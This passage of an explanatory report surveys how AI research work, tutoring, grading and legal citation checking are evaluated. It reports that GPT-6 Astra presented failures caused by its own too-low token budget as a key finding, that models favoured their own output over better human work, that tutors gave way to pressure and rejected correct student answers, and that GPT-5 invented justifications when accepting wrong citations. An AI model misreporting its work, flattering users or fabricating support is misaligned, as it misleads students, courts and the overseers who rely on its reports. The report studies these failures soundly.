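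Other writers accept machine checking as a partial answer. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) interprets the 1979 argument more narrowly than many of its critics did, as saying that mechanical checking works but readers make mathematics trustworthy. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman describes a proof as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who resists every claim until compelled to accept it. Lean automates the sceptic's role. Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but regards this belief as basically an appeal to authority until one has studied the proof. Most people who use a theorem already rely on authority, and a working checker is a better authority than a fluent manuscript that nobody has read.

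### AI models at research work

Most scientific reasoning is not proof, and no equivalent of Lean exists to check whether an experiment supports its conclusion. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested models on this kind of reasoning by giving them its own work to do. In a first round, which Mantell and Stewart describe in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), six models received 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff graded the output by the criteria they would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model.

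Hong, Burnham and Bye report in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that the top-scoring models in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average. Both did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that called for judgement. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run. Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try.

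In November, Epoch published results for newer models in Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

Two of the November findings matter most for anyone checking research done by AI. The models tended to rely on their first attempt, whereas a careful researcher who gets a surprising result suspects the set-up and repeats the experiment. The models also preferred their own output to better work by humans, so a model's approval of its own analysis is weak evidence of its quality.

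The scores reflect other flaws besides faulty reasoning. Fable 5.1, for example, did badly on one task because it crammed too much into a chart. Epoch chose the tasks and wrote the criteria itself, so a group with different standards might have ranked the models differently.

### A faulty set-up reported as a finding

Hong and colleagues describe one error of inference from the first round. GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment to evaluate other models. It set the token budget, the maximum amount of text each model could write per run, too low, so in 22% of runs the model under test could not return any answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

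The argument, with its missing step filled in, is:

1. In 22% of runs, the model under test returned no answer.
2. A model that returns no answer lacks the ability to solve the problem.
3. Therefore, in 22% of runs, the model lacked the ability to solve the problem.

The inference is valid and line 1 is true. Line 2 is false in this experiment because the models ran out of space before finishing.

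To see how much this can matter, suppose that 22 of 100 runs end without an answer, as in the real experiment, and that 60 of the other 78 give a correct answer (the 60 is an invented figure).

| Treatment of the 22 unfinished runs | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count them all as wrong | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Leave them out | 60 / 78 | 77% |
| Assume all would have been right | 82 / 100 | 82% |

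With a high enough text limit, the model's accuracy on these runs could be anywhere from 60% to 82%. Leaving out the unfinished runs probably gives too high a figure, because harder problems tend to need more text and so are more likely to hit the limit.

The error could also reverse a comparison. Suppose a second model writes shorter answers, finishes all 100 runs and gets 65 right. It appears to beat the first model by 65% to 60%, but with a higher limit the first model might have scored 75%. Reanalyzing the existing answers can't show which model is better, because the first model never finished some of its answers. Finding out requires rerunning the experiment with a higher limit.

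A reader could have caught Astra's mistake if the write-up gave the token limit and showed that the failed runs had all stopped there. A reader who sees only the conclusion can't tell whether the model ran out of tokens or could not solve the problem. Hong and colleagues report only this one case, so it shows that a leading model can make such an error but not how often.

### What it takes to settle a dispute

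Two mathematicians who disagree about a proof can go through it line by line until they find the step where they differ, using only the text, the definitions and the results it cites. OpenAI could establish its sign error within a day and attach an explanation of the gap to each withdrawn paper, without collecting any data.

Readers can also catch some errors in empirical work from the text alone. They can compare a conclusion with the reported results and notice that it extends a finding about one school to all schools. Models also invent references in scientific papers, as they do in legal briefs, and a search can expose these. But an empirical argument depends partly on facts outside the text, such as how the researchers chose their subjects and what would have happened under a different set-up.

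Inferring a cause from a correlation is the most familiar case. Suppose an AI model analyses exam results from a school that offered an AI tutor to anyone who wanted it. The 100 pupils who used the tutor averaged 74 marks and the 100 who did not averaged 68, so the model concludes that the tutor raised marks by 6. The arithmetic is right. Here are the same invented pupils divided by their earlier results:

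| Group | Strong pupils (average 80) | Weaker pupils (average 60) | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the tutor | 70 | 30 | 74 |
| Did not use it | 40 | 60 | 68 |

Strong pupils averaged 80 and weaker pupils 60 whether or not they used the tutor. The whole gap between users and non-users arises because strong pupils were more likely to sign up. The model's original sentence doesn't reveal this, but a checker with the pupils' earlier results could find it in minutes. If the school had kept no such records, or if the pupils differed in some unmeasured way, such as motivation, the existing data could not show whether the tutor helped. The school would have to give the tutor to randomly chosen pupils in a new group and compare their results with those of the rest.

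Leaked test data can also require a new experiment. If a model's training data included a test's questions, or close copies of them, a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. Researchers can't tell which from the score alone, so they need to test the model on new questions. Voss cites a 2024 study by the company Scale AI, which compared scores on GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, with scores on a parallel set that the models had not seen. Accuracy was up to 13% lower on the unseen set. The models in that study are long out of date, but the method still works.

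## How AI tutors and graders go wrong

A student who asks an AI model for help usually can't check the reply the way a mathematician can check an AI-written proof, because students ask about what they don't yet understand. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys of full-time UK undergraduates in which the share using generative AI to help with assessed work rose from 53% in 2024 to 94% in 2026.

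In education, AI explains topics, diagnoses students' mistakes and marks their work. A model can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another, so a high score in solving problems does not show that it can teach or mark.

### Right answers with wrong explanations

Suppose a student asks how to simplify 16/64 and the tutor replies, "There is a 6 on the top and a 6 on the bottom, so cancel them to get 1/4." The answer is right, but the student would learn a false rule. The same rule turns 26/64 into 2/4, when the correct answer is 13/32.

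Today's models are unlikely to make that mistake, but they make subtler ones. In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a model wrote feedback on a mock statistics exam that 70 students had taken. It had the correct answers, yet some of its explanations were wrong or incomplete. Six of them treated two measures of correlation, Pearson's and Spearman's, as interchangeable and left out that Spearman's also suits ranked data, such as satisfaction ratings. Another explanation brought birds and fish into a question about dogs and cats. That error probably does less harm, because a student can see that the question has no birds in it, while a student who is just learning about correlation has no way to notice what the other explanations leave out.

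As with the spacecraft statute, asking again may not expose an error. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) gave GPT-5.1 20 questions from a standard test of basic mechanics, 100 times each. The model got eleven questions right every time and three wrong every time. On two of those three, it chose the same wrong option in all 100 trials. The questions were screenshots, so the model may have misread some diagrams.

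### Finding a student's mistake

A tutor also has to judge the student's reasoning. A student who cancels the sixes in 16/64 gets the right answer, 1/4, but has a serious misconception that a tutor will miss if it only compares answers. A tutor can also make the opposite mistake and reject sound work because it differs from the expected solution.

In *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest*, Yasir, Li and colleagues (2026) measured both failures on logic proofs, where a computer can list every valid step. Seven language models each wrote proof steps as a student, then judged those same steps as a tutor. In one proof, the simulated student derived "if B, then not N" from "if not B, then not N". If B means "it is a rectangle" and N means "it is a square", the original statement is true but the student's is false, because some rectangles are squares. The AI tutor praised the step and wrongly called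 it the contrapositive, which would be "if N, then B".

All seven models recognised steps on the shortest route to the conclusion almost perfectly. They did much worse on other steps:

| Model | Valid but roundabout steps rejected | Wrong steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39% | 29% |
| o3 | 41% | 30% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 69% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 6% |

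Llama rejected about 94% of the wrong steps and 91% of the valid but roundabout ones, so its rejections were very weak evidence that a step was wrong. These figures come from fewer than 50 cases. Giving the models the full expert solution made almost no difference.

In *TutorGym* (2025), none of four models from 2024 beat chance at identifying students' incorrect steps. Newer models are much better at noticing errors. Apostolakis and colleagues tested 13 models, most of them from 2026, on trusses, the frameworks of straight bars that hold up bridges and roofs. When a worked solution contained a planted error, such as a reversed sign, every model named the faulty step at least 90% of the time. The test was close to a best case, because each solution was typed and neatly numbered and contained a single error of one of two types, nearly always in the first or second step.

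Mistakes are harder to locate in less tidy conversations. *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026) gave tutoring dialogues to four commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.5 Instant. Depending on the model, 91.5% to 100% of replies recognised that the student had made a mistake, 72.5% to 78% located it, and only 46.5% to 63.5% gave the student a concrete next step. An automated evaluator produced these scores, so they include its errors.

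The truss models differed most when a student doubted a correct solution. The student insisted it was wrong because friends, the professor and the answer key all had a different result, and asked where the mistake was.

| Model | Problems solved | Correct student work confirmed under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.0% | 98.5% |
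| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.0% | 46.5% |

On problems they had solved themselves, Gemini 4 Argon rejected the student's correct solution 1.6% of the time and GLM-5.3-Flash 50% of the time. This looks like the sycophancy of the legal models that accepted doctored regulations. The models could have recalculated the forces, though some doubt is reasonable when a professor and an answer key disagree with you. The researchers never asked a neutral question about correct work, so some of the rejections may come from a general tendency to find fault.

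Claims that an AI tutor corrects misconceptions need particular care. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) tested five small open models as tutors in more than 5,000 dialogues with simulated students. The tutors scored about the same when given the student's actual misconception as when given a different one. A vendor could also report a success rate of either 42.1% or 81.3% for the same dialogues, depending on whether a program looked for an exact match to the right answer or an AI judge, calibrated against human ratings, did the scoring.

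### The LearnLM trial

The most informative classroom test of what an AI tutor writes was a 2025 trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the online maths platform Eedi, describes the trial of LearnLM, a Google model tuned for teaching. When a pupil in the tutoring group got a question wrong, Eedi randomly chose either a human tutor or LearnLM to help. A human tutor read every LearnLM message before the pupil saw it and could approve, edit or replace it.

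The tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 draft messages unchanged, or 76.4% counting those in which they altered only a character or two, often an emoji. Most changes had little to do with accuracy. The tutors adjusted the pace in 44.3% of them, typically because the model kept asking questions after the pupil had understood, and the tone in 19.5%.

The tutors later found five factual errors, which the report gives as 0.1% of all drafts, but they checked only the 926 drafts that they had edited or replaced. They would have missed any error in a draft they had approved unchanged, so 0.1% is a minimum. The platform also gave LearnLM the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception. The trial therefore shows that the model could turn a correct diagnosis into a good reply, but it didn't test whether the model could make the diagnosis itself.

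Pupils learned at least as much with LearnLM as with human tutors alone. They answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time after a session with LearnLM, 60.7% after one with a human tutor and 56.2% after a written hint. The 5.5-point lead over human tutors is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4 points. Brazão (2026), in *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*, registered a larger UK trial that will measure progress on a standardised maths test.

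### When the tutor is wrong and nobody steps in

Most students use chatbots without a supervising tutor. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a statistics chatbot with planted errors and let learners use it while working through practice problems. Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) reports that the 177 participants had an online textbook, a search engine, a button under every reply for reporting errors, and a small cash bonus for using the button. On average, they had about a 15% chance of reporting an error.

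Learners whose chatbot made errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made none. Learners with little prior knowledge had larger drops. Some of them checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already believed, which doesn't work for someone who knows little or starts with the wrong idea.

*When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) reports a second experiment, in which 252 learners worked on twelve maths problems. Three groups received feedback that was always right, wrong half the time or always wrong, and a fourth received none. Learners whose feedback was always right or always wrong improved more than those who received none, but learners whose feedback was wrong half the time did not improve significantly more. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners who saw only errors noticed them and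 thought harder, which fits the extra time they took and the confusion they reported. Learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback, but prior knowledge did not change how much the feedback helped. An AI tutor in real use is wrong only occasionally, so learners have less reason to become suspicious.

People judge answers better when that is their only task. Deutsch and Oca showed 38 engineering students four GPT-5.1 solutions, two right and two wrong. The students rejected 92% of the wrong solutions but also 21% of the correct ones. If these rates held for a tutor that was wrong 5% of the time, students checking 1,000 solutions would reject 46 of the 50 wrong ones and about 200 of the 950 correct ones. Fewer than one in five rejections would be justified. In this small sample, students who used AI more often were worse at telling correct solutions from wrong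 ones.

Changing how the chatbot writes only partly helps. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that shorter replies made learners better at spotting logical fallacies. Making the chatbot express uncertainty in every reply led learners to adopt fewer wrong answers, but had mixed effects on learning. When every reply sounds uncertain, learners can't use that uncertainty to decide which answers to check.

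### Whether AI tutoring helps overall

Even with such errors, most trials of purpose-built AI tutors have found that students learn more. The largest, *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), tested 2,383 students recruited across all majors on new questions in the style of the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam. After an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, students improved by about 6 percentage points more than a control group that watched unrelated videos. Across the whole exam, the average gain was statistically equivalent to that from human tutoring, though the study could not establish this for the verbal section alone. Students using GPT-5.4 mini disputed its answers to about 11% of the maths practice problems they attempted, but nobody checked how often the students were right. The test came straight after the lesson, so the study does not show how much students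 remembered later.

Whether an AI tutor helps or harms learning depends heavily on its design. Apostolakis and colleagues summarise a trial with nearly 1,000 high school students in which unrestricted access to GPT-4 improved practice scores but lowered exam scores by 17% when students later worked without AI. A version with teaching safeguards mostly removed the harm. In a university physics course, an AI tutor built around active learning roughly doubled learning gains. Both successful tutors guided students instead of giving them answers, and both worked from verified solutions.

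*Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) tested the guidance separately in an experiment where 400 adults practised setting up equations. Those who answered an AI tutor's guiding questions after each mistake learned more, while a personalised explanation of the mistake had no detectable benefit over a good general one. AI can also assist a human tutor. J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States* reports that 66% of students passed a short test at the end of a lesson when their tutor had AI suggestions, compared with 62% when the tutor had none.

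These gains are compatible with the damage in the planted-error experiment. Each error there lowered learners' scores on the affected problems by roughly 35 points. A chatbot that made such an error on one problem in 20 would lower the average by less than 2 points, compared with a gain of 6, though the comparison is rough because the tests were different. A well-designed AI tutor is probably better than no tutor for most students, but it can still harm a beginner who believes one of its errors.

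### Measuring a grader

Marking needs a different measure, because most marks are neither simply right nor simply wrong. Giving 17 out of 20 instead of 18 matters less than giving 8. The usual measure is *quadratic weighted kappa* (QWK), which compares the disagreement between two graders with the disagreement that chance would produce:

QWK = 1 − Σ(w × O) / Σ(w × E), where w = (u − v)² / (L − 1)²

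Here u and v are the marks the two graders give, and L is the number of possible marks. O is the share of answers that receive each pair of marks. E is the share that would receive that pair if each grader kept the same overall spread of marks but handed them out at random. The weight w grows with the square of the difference between u and v. QWK is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

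Suppose a teacher and an AI grader each mark ten answers out of 2:

| | AI gives 0 | AI gives 1 | AI gives 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher gives 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Teacher gives 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Teacher gives 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

With three possible marks, a disagreement of one mark has a weight of 1/4 and one of two marks has a weight of 1. Four of the ten answers are one mark apart, so the observed disagreement is 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.10. Each grader gave 30% of answers a mark of 0, 40% a mark of 1 and 30% a mark of 2. With those proportions, 48% of answers would be one mark apart by chance and 18% would be two marks apart, so the expected disagreement is 0.48 × 1/4 + 0.18 × 1 = 0.30. QWK is therefore 1 − 0.10/0.30 = 0.67. If the graders had instead disagreed on only two answers, by two marks each and in opposite directions, QWK would have been 0.33.

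*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) points out that simple correlation between AI and human scores can be high even when agreement is low. An AI grader that always gave three marks fewer than the teacher would still correlate perfectly with the teacher's marks.

Developers often treat a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.70 as good enough. Researchers at ETS, which runs the GRE, popularised this threshold in 2012. Its justification comes from correlation, where a value of 0.70 means that one grader's marks account for about half the variation in the other's (0.70 squared is 0.49). The threshold is a convention and doesn't take into account how well human markers agree on the same task.

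For *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, Fox, Samra and Jung (2026) collected 32,534 answers to mock papers for GCSEs, the exams that most pupils in England take at 16. Two qualified examiners marked each answer.

| Subject | Best model | QWK, model and examiners | QWK, examiner and examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | GPT-5.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Maths | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.84 |
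| Sciences | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.69 |

The examiners themselves would fail the 0.70 test in English and the sciences. In maths, a model could pass it and still be much less consistent than a second examiner.

These are strong results for the models, but they don't show that the models mark better than examiners. A model can score well by giving marks near the middle. If one examiner gives an essay 18 and another gives it 22, a model that gives 20 is two marks from each examiner, while the examiners are four marks apart. Fox and colleagues work for Medly AI, which supplied the mock exams, and the English result covers only eight questions.

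### What a high average hides

Suppose an AI grader and a teacher mark the same 100 answers from 0 to 4, and the teacher gives each mark to 20 answers. They agree on 95. The other five are correct but use a method that isn't in the mark scheme, and the teacher gives them 4 while the AI gives them 0. The quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is still 0.80, well above the threshold, even though the AI failed every student who used that method.

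A similar problem appeared in real courses in *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), where the AI grader sometimes gave lower marks because a student's approach differed from the instructor's. Suppose students must prove that n² + n is always even. The instructor might treat odd and even n separately, while a student might write n² + n as n(n + 1) and note that one of two consecutive numbers must be even. Both proofs are valid. The AI grader also marked students down for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip. On one late part of a problem, graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed with each other 93% of the time, while the AI agreed with either group 33%.

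AI graders can also be too lenient. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four models mark 224 real answers from high school maths exams. The best model, Qwen 3.5 Plus, was at least two marks off on 26% of the answers, and GPT-5.2 on 41%. A second person marked 50 of the answers and was never at least two marks off. When Gemini 3 Pro was that far from the experts' marks, it had often given partial credit for work that followed from a calculation error, or missed a gap in the logic. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) also found that AI graders slightly but consistently over-marked imperfect handwritten solutions.

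The contrast with the GCSE results probably has several causes. Many GCSE questions carry only one or two marks, whereas Mao and colleagues used long problems on topics such as derivatives and conic sections, and tested slightly older models. They also had the models mark solutions that other AI models had written in the style of students. Gemini 3 Pro was two or more marks off on only 13% of these, compared with 29% of real students' answers. A company that tests its grader on AI-written answers will therefore overestimate how well it works.

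Some groups of students may lose marks for how they write. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Llama and Qwen models gave lower marks to essays with informal or non-native phrasing, but showed little such bias in maths and programming. Both models agreed only weakly with human markers overall, so a better grader might not have this bias. Agreement with human marks can also conceal a bias when the human marks contain it too. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) found that, for one essay topic, the writers' demographic characteristics alone predicted their scores with 81% accuracy. A grader that learned and repeated this pattern would score higher on QWK, a measure of agreement with human marks. The same study found that automated graders struggled with very low and very high scores.

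*Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) reports QWK, the share of exact matches and the average signed error, which shows whether a grader is harsh or lenient. The last two figures are also averages, so they need to be broken down by group. In the example of 100 answers, the AI's marks are only 0.2 too low on average, but 4 too low for the five students who used the unusual method.

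## Checking claims and citations against their sources

A claim with a citation is easier to check than an essay grade, because the source is a fixed text that anyone with access can read. When an AI grader and a teacher disagree about an essay, there is no such text to show which of them is right. A computer can partly check every citation in a brief or paper, but the rest takes careful reading.

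### From the claim to the passage

A full check of a cited claim has six steps:

1. Extract the claim and the citation that goes with it.
2. Confirm that the source exists.
3. Confirm that the name and the reference belong to the same source.
4. Find the passage that the claim relies on.
5. Compare any quotation with the passage, word for word.
6. Judge whether the passage supports the claim.

A US legal citation contains most of what a checker needs. *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993) is a Tenth Circuit decision that starts on page 762 of volume 997 of the F.2d law reports, and the relevant passage is on page 767. A program can do steps 2 and 3 by checking in a database whether a decision starts at that page and whether its name is *Aves v. Shah*. Steps 4 to 6 require the text of the decision. A program can search the text for a quotation, as long as it allows for the dots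 and brackets that mark deliberate changes, but step 6 takes judgement.

Step 1 is harder than it looks because one sentence can contain several claims. For example, "The court cancelled the contract because the seller had lied" makes one claim about the result and another about the reason, and a source may support only the claim about the result. The Farris brief's use of *Anthony* had this fault.

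Looking up a citation is free for most published US cases. Hicks describes Citation Lookup, a tool on CourtListener, the free database of court records run by the non-profit Free Law Project. It finds one citation at a time, and a related service for developers checks a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. Neither checks whether a case supports the claim it is cited for. Lawyers also need to check whether a later court has overturned the decision, and they do this with a *citator*, a database of how later cases treated earlier ones. The established citators require a paid subscription.

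### Five kinds of citation error

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts faulty citations from court filings into five kinds. In the examples below, the wrong page and the misquotation are errors planted for the paper's tests, and the other three come from real filings.

| Error | Example | What it takes to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no known case | A lookup |
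| Mismatched name | The name *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with the database number of *Dolberry v. Jakob* | A lookup |
| Wrong page | A reference to page 511 for a passage on page 514 | The text, with page numbers |
| Misquotation | "resides within those exclusions" where the original has "falls within those carve-outs" | The text |
| Misrepresented content | *Blackwell v. Eskin*, cited for a rule about defamation claims that is not in the decision | The text and a judgement about its meaning |

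The last kind, a misgrounded claim, is the most likely to mislead a court, since a wrong page number is often just a nuisance and a misquotation may leave the meaning intact.

### How well AI agents find the errors

To test whether AI can find these errors, Liu and colleagues built a benchmark called LePhantomCite from 1,300 short excerpts. They took 1,000 of them from 245 briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and planted errors in half. Older language models wrote the other 300, which describe court rulings. The researchers checked these against Westlaw and found only 42 correct. The full benchmark has 4,499 citations, and 1,107 of them, about a quarter, are wrong.

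On a test set of 390 excerpts, GPT-5 worked as an *agent*, meaning that it could choose its own actions over many steps, up to 30 per excerpt. It could look up citations, search the web and read decisions. It found 84.4% of the errors, compared with 58.2% without these tools. Liu and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash in the same way and tested Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software.

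| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, non-existent cases | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Recall, mismatched names | 100% | 83.8% | 100% |
| Recall, wrong pages | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Recall, misquotations | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% |
| Recall, misrepresented content | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% |
| Recall, all errors | 84.4% | 62.8% | 66.9% |
| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% | 16.9% |

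*Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, an earlier summary of the project by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, gave similar figures for GPT-5 overall (82.8%) and on misrepresented content (84.0%), but only 18.2% on wrong pages. The newer figure for wrong pages has a margin of error of ±16 points. The researchers blame missing data for the poor results on pages. Many free copies of decisions lack the official page numbers, which Westlaw and LexisNexis provide to subscribers. About a fifth of the decisions the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text.

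The perfect score on non-existent cases may overstate how well agents detect them. The researchers made these citations by inventing law report series, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th", so a model that knows the real series could reject the citations without a search. But GPT-5 also found every mismatched name, which usually requires a lookup, so agents probably catch most invented cases.

False alarms are a bigger problem. About six in ten of the passages GPT-5 flagged were correct (a precision of 40.8%). Precision would probably be even lower in a real brief, because far fewer than a quarter of the citations are likely to be wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 raised fewer false alarms but missed more than a third of the errors.

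Some false alarms come from gaps in the database. The test excerpts contained 132 genuine citations that searches of CourtListener did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them, apparently treating a failed search as proof that the case was invented, while GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the citations it did not flag in other ways, for instance by finding another decision that cited the same case. A failed search is a reason to look elsewhere, but it is not enough evidence on its own to accuse a lawyer of inventing a case.

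A few of GPT-5's apparent false alarms were real mistakes by human lawyers. One brief from before the AI era cited volume 216 instead of volume 276, and nobody had noticed. The agent found more than ten such slips.

GPT-5 missed many errors for reasons that had little to do with legal understanding. Liu and colleagues traced 36.7% of the misses they examined to the 30-step limit, which GPT-5 often reached after repeating a search that had already failed. In another 30.6%, it stopped early, skipped part of the text or gave its answer in the wrong format. The typical excerpt had only two citations, but the longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000. A tool that checks whole briefs therefore needs a separate step limit for each citation, or it may run out of steps before it reaches the last ones.

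### Does the passage support the claim?

An agent can fail on LePhantomCite because it never finds the right text. Verma (2026) removed the search step in *Is this Citation on Point?* by giving models a paragraph from a court opinion or brief and the text of the cited page, then asking whether the page supported the claim. Some citations were genuine. In others, Verma had swapped in an unrelated case, another case from the same document, or a different page of the same case.

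The 14 model set-ups caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases and 74% to 93% of the cases taken from the same document. They caught only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages from the right case in court opinions, and 52% to 83% in briefs. Missing page numbers can't explain these failures, because the models were given the page.

In one example, the original text cited page 364 of a decision about a Donald Trump casino for the point that courts must read statements in context. Verma changed the page to 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation, and its explanation falsely included the claim that the page "explicitly says" something about context. About two-thirds of GPT-5's misses included an invented justification like this, which a reviewer who reads only the model's explanation is likely to believe.

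Most of the altered citations included a quotation. In 92% of the cases where GPT-5 wrongly accepted one of these citations, the quoted words were not on the page. An ordinary text search would have caught nearly all of these errors, so a good tool should use one for step 5 instead of asking a language model whether the quotation is there.

Verma also tried a stricter prompt, which told the models to look for quoted words and not to accept a page merely because it was on the right topic. Recall rose for every model, but so did the false-alarm rate. Here are the results for briefs, applied to an invented stack of 1,000 citations in which 50 point to the wrong page:

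| Model and prompt | Recall | False-alarm rate | Wrong pages caught (of 50) | Correct citations flagged (of 950) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary | 54.0% | 5.4% | 27 | 51 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 77.3% | 7.1% | 39 | 67 | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning, ordinary | 82.0% | 14.4% | 41 | 137 | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning, strict | 89.0% | 21.1% | 45 | 200 | 18% |

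Verma concludes that the stricter prompt makes models more suspicious of all citations without making them better at telling good ones from bad. That fits GPT-5.4, which caught about four more wrong pages but raised more than 60 extra false alarms. It doesn't fit Claude Opus 4.6, which caught 12 more wrong pages with 16 extra false alarms, so a better prompt does improve checking for some models.

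True recall may be somewhat higher than these figures, because some altered citations could still support the claim by chance. Legal analysts who checked a small sample agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time.

Models did better on a second benchmark. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested seven models on 3,396 short claims about recent decisions of New York's highest court. The claims imitate the notes that lawyers put in brackets after a citation, such as "(holding that the crime qualifies for bail)". The models were given the full decision and labelled each claim as supported, refuted or not found. Gemini 3 Flash was right 97% of the time, and only Llama 3.3 70B scored below 90%.

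On average, the models wrongly accepted 4.3% of the claims that the court's decision refuted, but 15.4% of the claims that it neither supported nor refuted. Llama accepted nearly half of the claims in this second group. The hardest claims to reject were those that added a relevant precedent the court had never mentioned.

In some cases the models relied on background knowledge of the law. One claim described an appeal as concerning a driver who had left the scene of an injury accident. The decision doesn't include this description, only a citation to the section of the traffic law that defines the offence. Most of the models marked the claim as supported. Many lawyers would too, since the description is accurate, so labelling it unsupported seems too strict. But relying on background knowledge is dangerous when a claim is true in general and the cited court never decided it, because a precedent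 has authority only for what the court decided.

Gemini's score of 97% may be partly due to how Demir and Canbaz built the test. They used Gemini 3 Flash to collect the real notes that served as templates, and apparently also to write the test claims. Only eight of the 3,396 claims fooled all seven models, while 290 fooled at least three. Checking claims with several models should therefore catch many of the errors that one of them misses.

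The two benchmarks give such different results mainly because Demir and Canbaz test whether a claim fits anything in the whole decision, while Verma tests whether it fits one particular page. A vendor that advertises 97% accuracy at checking citations may have run only the easier test.

### False references in court filings

Liu and colleagues also measured how often models produce false citations. They gave eight versions of ChatGPT 92 drafting tasks modelled on real filings that had cited invented cases, and checked more than 8,000 citations in the results. Each version had been the free default at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The share of citations that named a non-existent case or put the wrong name to a reference fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, but was 6.57% with GPT-5.1. Newer versions also cited more cases per document, and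 less famous ones, which take longer to check. The newest model they tested is now a year old, and they didn't count misrepresented cases.

The fullest record of false citations in court is a database by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. It contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Hicks reports that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

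Liu and colleagues describe the number of such filings as growing steadily and argue that the problem will not correct itself. Charlotin's quarterly figures for 2026 suggest that it may be starting to:

| Quarter of 2026 | Cases |
|---|---|
| First | 462 |
| Second | 435 |
| Third | 376 |
| Fourth (to 23 November) | 117 |

These add up to 1,390, more than in all earlier years together, even though each quarter has brought fewer cases than the one before. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools for the decline, and told Robert that there are not that many cases, "all things considered". But the database includes only false citations that a court noticed and wrote about. An invented case is much easier to notice than a real one that doesn't support the claim, so a fall in the quarterly count is weak evidence that misgrounded claims are becoming rarer.

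### False references in science

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used large public indexes to check 111 million references from 2.5 million scientific papers. The researchers searched for each reference's title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and found 95.1% of the titles. They then removed items that were not academic works, corrected titles that their software had misread, and looked for the rest on Google Scholar.

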